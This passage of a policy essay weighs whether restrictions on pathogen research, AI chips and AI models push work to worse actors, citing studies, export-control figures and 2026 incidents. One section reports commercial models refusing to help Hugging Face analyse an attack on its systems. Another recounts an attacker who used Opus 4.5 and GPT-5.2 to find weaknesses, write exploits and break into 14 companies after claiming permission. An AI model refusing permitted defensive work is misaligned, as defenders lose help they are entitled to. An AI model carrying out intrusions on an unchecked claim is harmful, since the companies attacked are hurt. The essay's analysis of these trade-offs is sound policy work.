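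The largest change was in cost. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of research papers for every million dollars of funding.

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unlisted bacterium also became more expensive. Allowing for that, the extra rise was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped to design the original rules, argues that regulation can't explain all of this extra rise. The study didn't account for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in expensive high-security laboratories. The government was also spending heavily on the field, and new laboratories cost a great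 deal before they produce any papers.

The same increase in funding explains why output grew. Rules such as background checks and locked freezers probably slowed research a little, but the funding increased it by much more. The rise in the number of papers after 2002 is therefore not good evidence that the rules stimulated research.

The rules put off some careful people. A few prominent scientists announced they would give up this work, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections instead of registering them. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93% agreed that somebody should regulate these pathogens. None of these figures shows whether laboratories in other countries took up work that Americans had dropped.

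### Where gain-of-function research is done

Nobody appears to have applied Furman's method to the American funding pause of 2014 or the suspension of 2025. The closest study is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It used machine learning and expert review to identify about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022. About 53% had an author at an American institution and 21% had one at a Chinese institution.

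These shares pool 22 years of papers, so they can't show whether research moved after 2014. They also cover far more than the disputed experiments. Research that weakens pathogens was more common in the survey than research that strengthens them, and many of the papers were about developing vaccines. The survey left out unpublished work and papers in Chinese, so it could have missed research that moved out of sight.

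The relevant numbers may be too small for statistics anyway. About 2% of the papers, some 140 over 22 years, involved infecting ferrets, the animals at the centre of the bird flu dispute. That is about six a year worldwide, on every pathogen and for every purpose. If the research behind two of those six moved from Wisconsin to Wuhan, nobody could tell the change from chance. It would be more informative to trace where the scientists, samples and ideas went from the 21 projects that the 2014 pause stopped and the 40 that agencies suspended in 2025.

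Some evidence suggests that research stopped instead of moving. *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (Undark, 2024) reports scientists saying that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. Americans also wrote more papers on this kind of research with Chinese colleagues than with those from any other foreign country, so some of the people best placed to continue a project abroad were already working on it. The 2025 order cut off American money for many of those partnerships, but papers on work begun since then are only now starting to appear.

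### Can the rival supply it?

The argument that a rival will supply what a government restricts holds only if the rival is able to. Helen Toner, who leads CSET, proposed a test in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours: if you refuse to sell something to people, "what will they do instead?" A country that stops exporting light bulbs achieves nothing, because its customers can buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so a buyer cut off from it has no other supplier and little hope of creating one soon.

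Toner applied this test to a plan to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Companies argued that China would make the same deal if the United States refused. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that China couldn't make the chips, and Toner agreed that the companies' claim was "totally disconnected from the reality". An estimate from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, supports her. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. That left far too few for the Emirates. The estimate covered only 2025, so anyone using it now would have to check how much Chinese factories have expanded.

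#### Did the controls create the substitute?

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Opponents argue that this gave China's own chipmakers the customers they needed. Some evidence supports this. In 2023, Huawei surprised American officials with a phone that had an advanced processor made by a Chinese factory. In 2025, the Chinese government turned away some Nvidia chips that Washington was considering allowing into China, which reserved more of the market for domestic makers.

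But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Toner points out that by 2015 at the latest its leaders assumed the United States would cut them off, and that American measures against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei later confirmed this. She doubts that controls on chipmaking machines changed China's plans much, but thinks the effect of controls on chips is more debatable. She also suspects that China's refusal of Nvidia chips may have been a bargaining position.

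The chip shortage seems to have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese models have nonetheless stayed within months of the best American ones. Scarcity may have pushed their developers to train more efficiently, and they may also have had help from distillation and from chips they weren't supposed to have, as the White House alleges of Moonshot.

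Chip controls could also have encouraged open release. A laboratory without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its weights and let foreign companies run the model. If this is partly why Chinese developers publish, controls meant to slow them have put more models where nobody can monitor or recall them. But publishing also attracts users and researchers, so it is hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

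Whether a Chinese substitute means the controls have failed depends on what they are for. Toner describes how American officials first talked about military uses and human-rights abuses, then about holding back China's most advanced AI, and later about keeping a larger share of the chip market. A slower chip that Huawei can make only in small numbers defeats the market-share aim but is compatible with holding back China's most advanced AI.

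A restriction that works can also make theft more attractive. Toner doesn't think American companies are on track to stop China from stealing their best models. Her main hope is that China sees the gap between open and closed models as too small to make theft worthwhile. By that reasoning, the further ahead of open models a withheld model is, the more likely someone is to steal it.

### Customers who switch

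Customers' responses to a restriction are easiest to see when the restriction has a definite date, as with police raids on criminal software services. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has repeatedly shut down services criminals use to break into computers. Police disrupted one service, Bumblebee, in May 2024, but it was back by October. Two others also returned, SystemBC within three months and DanaBot within six. In the meantime, many customers moved to Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data, until police took that down too in November 2025.

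These customers did switch, which reduced the benefit of the raids but did not eliminate it. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time reworking their attacks after each raid. Sellers also grew more suspicious and choosier about whom they dealt with, which presumably made it harder for newcomers to start.

#### American companies and Chinese models

The evidence about legitimate customers is much less clear. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models.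 They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

The chairs attribute the trend to the models being cheap, easy to customise and good. Only the ease of customisation has much to do with restriction, because the leading American developers don't publish their weights. But they withhold them partly to protect their business, and would probably do so even if no model were dangerous.

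Price seems to have attracted companies to Chinese models before the restrictions began. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he praised as good, fast and cheap. That was six months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and eight months before the government's order about foreign nationals. The price differences, more than fortyfold in one of AISI's comparisons, are also large enough to explain much of the shift by themselves.

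The use of Chinese models and restrictions on American ones both increased in 2026, but this doesn't show that the restrictions made customers switch. Better and cheaper Chinese models would have gained customers anyway. Officials and developers may even have tightened their rules because they saw dangerous capabilities spreading.

The events of June are a better test, because the public could not use Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July for reasons unrelated to price. A company that hosts many developers' models could check whether Fable's customers moved to open-weight models or to other American closed models in those weeks, and how many came back in July. The order caused only an inconvenience if most went to GPT-5.5 and returned, but it moved customers to a product with weaker safeguards if many went to Kimi and stayed.

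The restriction the chairs propose would also have side effects. A contractor that had to give up Chinese models could pay more for a closed American model or settle for an American open-weight one, though even the best of those trails its Chinese rivals.

### A defender refused and an attacker helped

Cause and effect are easier to trace in single incidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, was investigating an attack on its systems. Commercial models refused to help analyse the attack, so the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model on the company's own computers.

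Such refusals are a predictable mistake, because the records of an attack are full of the attacker's commands, and a request to explain them can look much like a request for help with an attack. In this case a safeguard delayed defenders when they needed to act quickly, and led them to switch to a product with fewer safeguards. Commey warns of this situation, in which restriction delays defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at.

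Hugging Face was unusually well placed to cope because its business is open-weight models. A hospital in the same position might have had no one who could set up a replacement, so an ordinary defender could lose more than this incident suggests. However, running a model in-house also lets investigators examine records that contain passwords and customers' data without sending them to another company. Some would choose to do that even if no commercial model refused to help.

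An attacker had a much easier time with closed models. Uren recounts a June 2026 report by security researchers OALABS on a young man in Ethiopia who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He wasn't very skilled and often gave only vague instructions. The models found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The attacker claimed that the companies had given him permission to test their security, and the models could not check this.

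He gave himself away by carelessly editing his CV on a hacked computer that he was using to launch attacks. OALABS received a copy of his files from that computer and discovered the edits. Both developers could have closed his accounts, but Uren doesn't mention either of them noticing him.

These two incidents may reflect a trade-off in how strict safeguards are, too loose in the attacker's case and too tight in Hugging Face's, rather than a general tendency to stop defenders and let attackers through. The attacker used models from late 2025, and developers had tightened their safeguards against hacking by the following summer. Stricter filters would have made his work harder, but they would also have made models more likely to refuse Hugging Face's requests.

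They are also only the cases that became known. A criminal who gives up after a refusal leaves no trail for researchers, and an investigator whose model helps as expected has no reason to write about it. Even a model that refused 60% of attackers' requests and 5% of defenders' would still help some attackers and refuse some defenders. Developers could settle the question by testing their models on matched sets of requests from real investigations and real attacks, and publishing the refusal rate for each.

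Uren concludes that nobody can distinguish an attack from legitimate security work without knowing what the user intends. That is a good argument against relying on the wording of a request, but a weaker one against checking who is asking, which Anthropic began to do more widely in October with its three levels of access. Such a scheme would help a company like Hugging Face only if the company had applied before the attack, because an investigator with an intruder in the network can't wait for an application to be approved.

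### What "worse" means

One actor can be worse than another because it intends harm, has weaker safeguards, or is harder to hold to account. An actor that is worse in one of these ways is often no worse in the others. Morse recounts that investigators concluded the anthrax in the 2001 letters had probably come from a federal laboratory, so whoever sent it had presumably got it from a place with trained staff, supervisors and locked doors. In 1995, by contrast, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. He broke the law by lying to the supplier, but no law then prohibited him from having the bacteria. Police recovered the vials unopened.

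The select-agent rules closed that route and gave the authorities a list of everyone with approved access, more than 13,000 people by the end of 2012. The rules protect less against a trusted employee with bad intentions, though the government later added checks on people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. If the rules had pushed some research to foreign universities, the scientists there would mostly have been as well-meaning as the Americans they replaced. The danger would have come from weaker containment, or from having no inspector to find it.

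Intent matters most for deliberate attacks, and switching products doesn't change it. Suppose 10,000 customers leave a closed model because its filters annoy them, and ten of them are criminals. Nearly all the switching is then harmless, and the number of customers who switched greatly overstates the danger. The danger depends on how much more the ten can do with the new model, which may be very little if they were already getting what they wanted, as the attacker in the OALABS case was.

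Weaker safeguards can still hurt honest users. Testers observed GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions, and a company that gives such a model access to its systems could suffer unintended damage. When customers switch, the developers that spend the most on safeguards also lose revenue.

Open-weight models can make it harder to hold someone accountable after something goes wrong. A closed model's developer can give an attacker's records to the police, but no outsider has such records if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately. Hugging Face also ran its model privately, but it is a known company that courts and customers can hold responsible. For legitimate businesses, a move to open weights mainly shifts responsibility from the developer to the user, while for criminals it removes the only outside party that might have been monitoring them.
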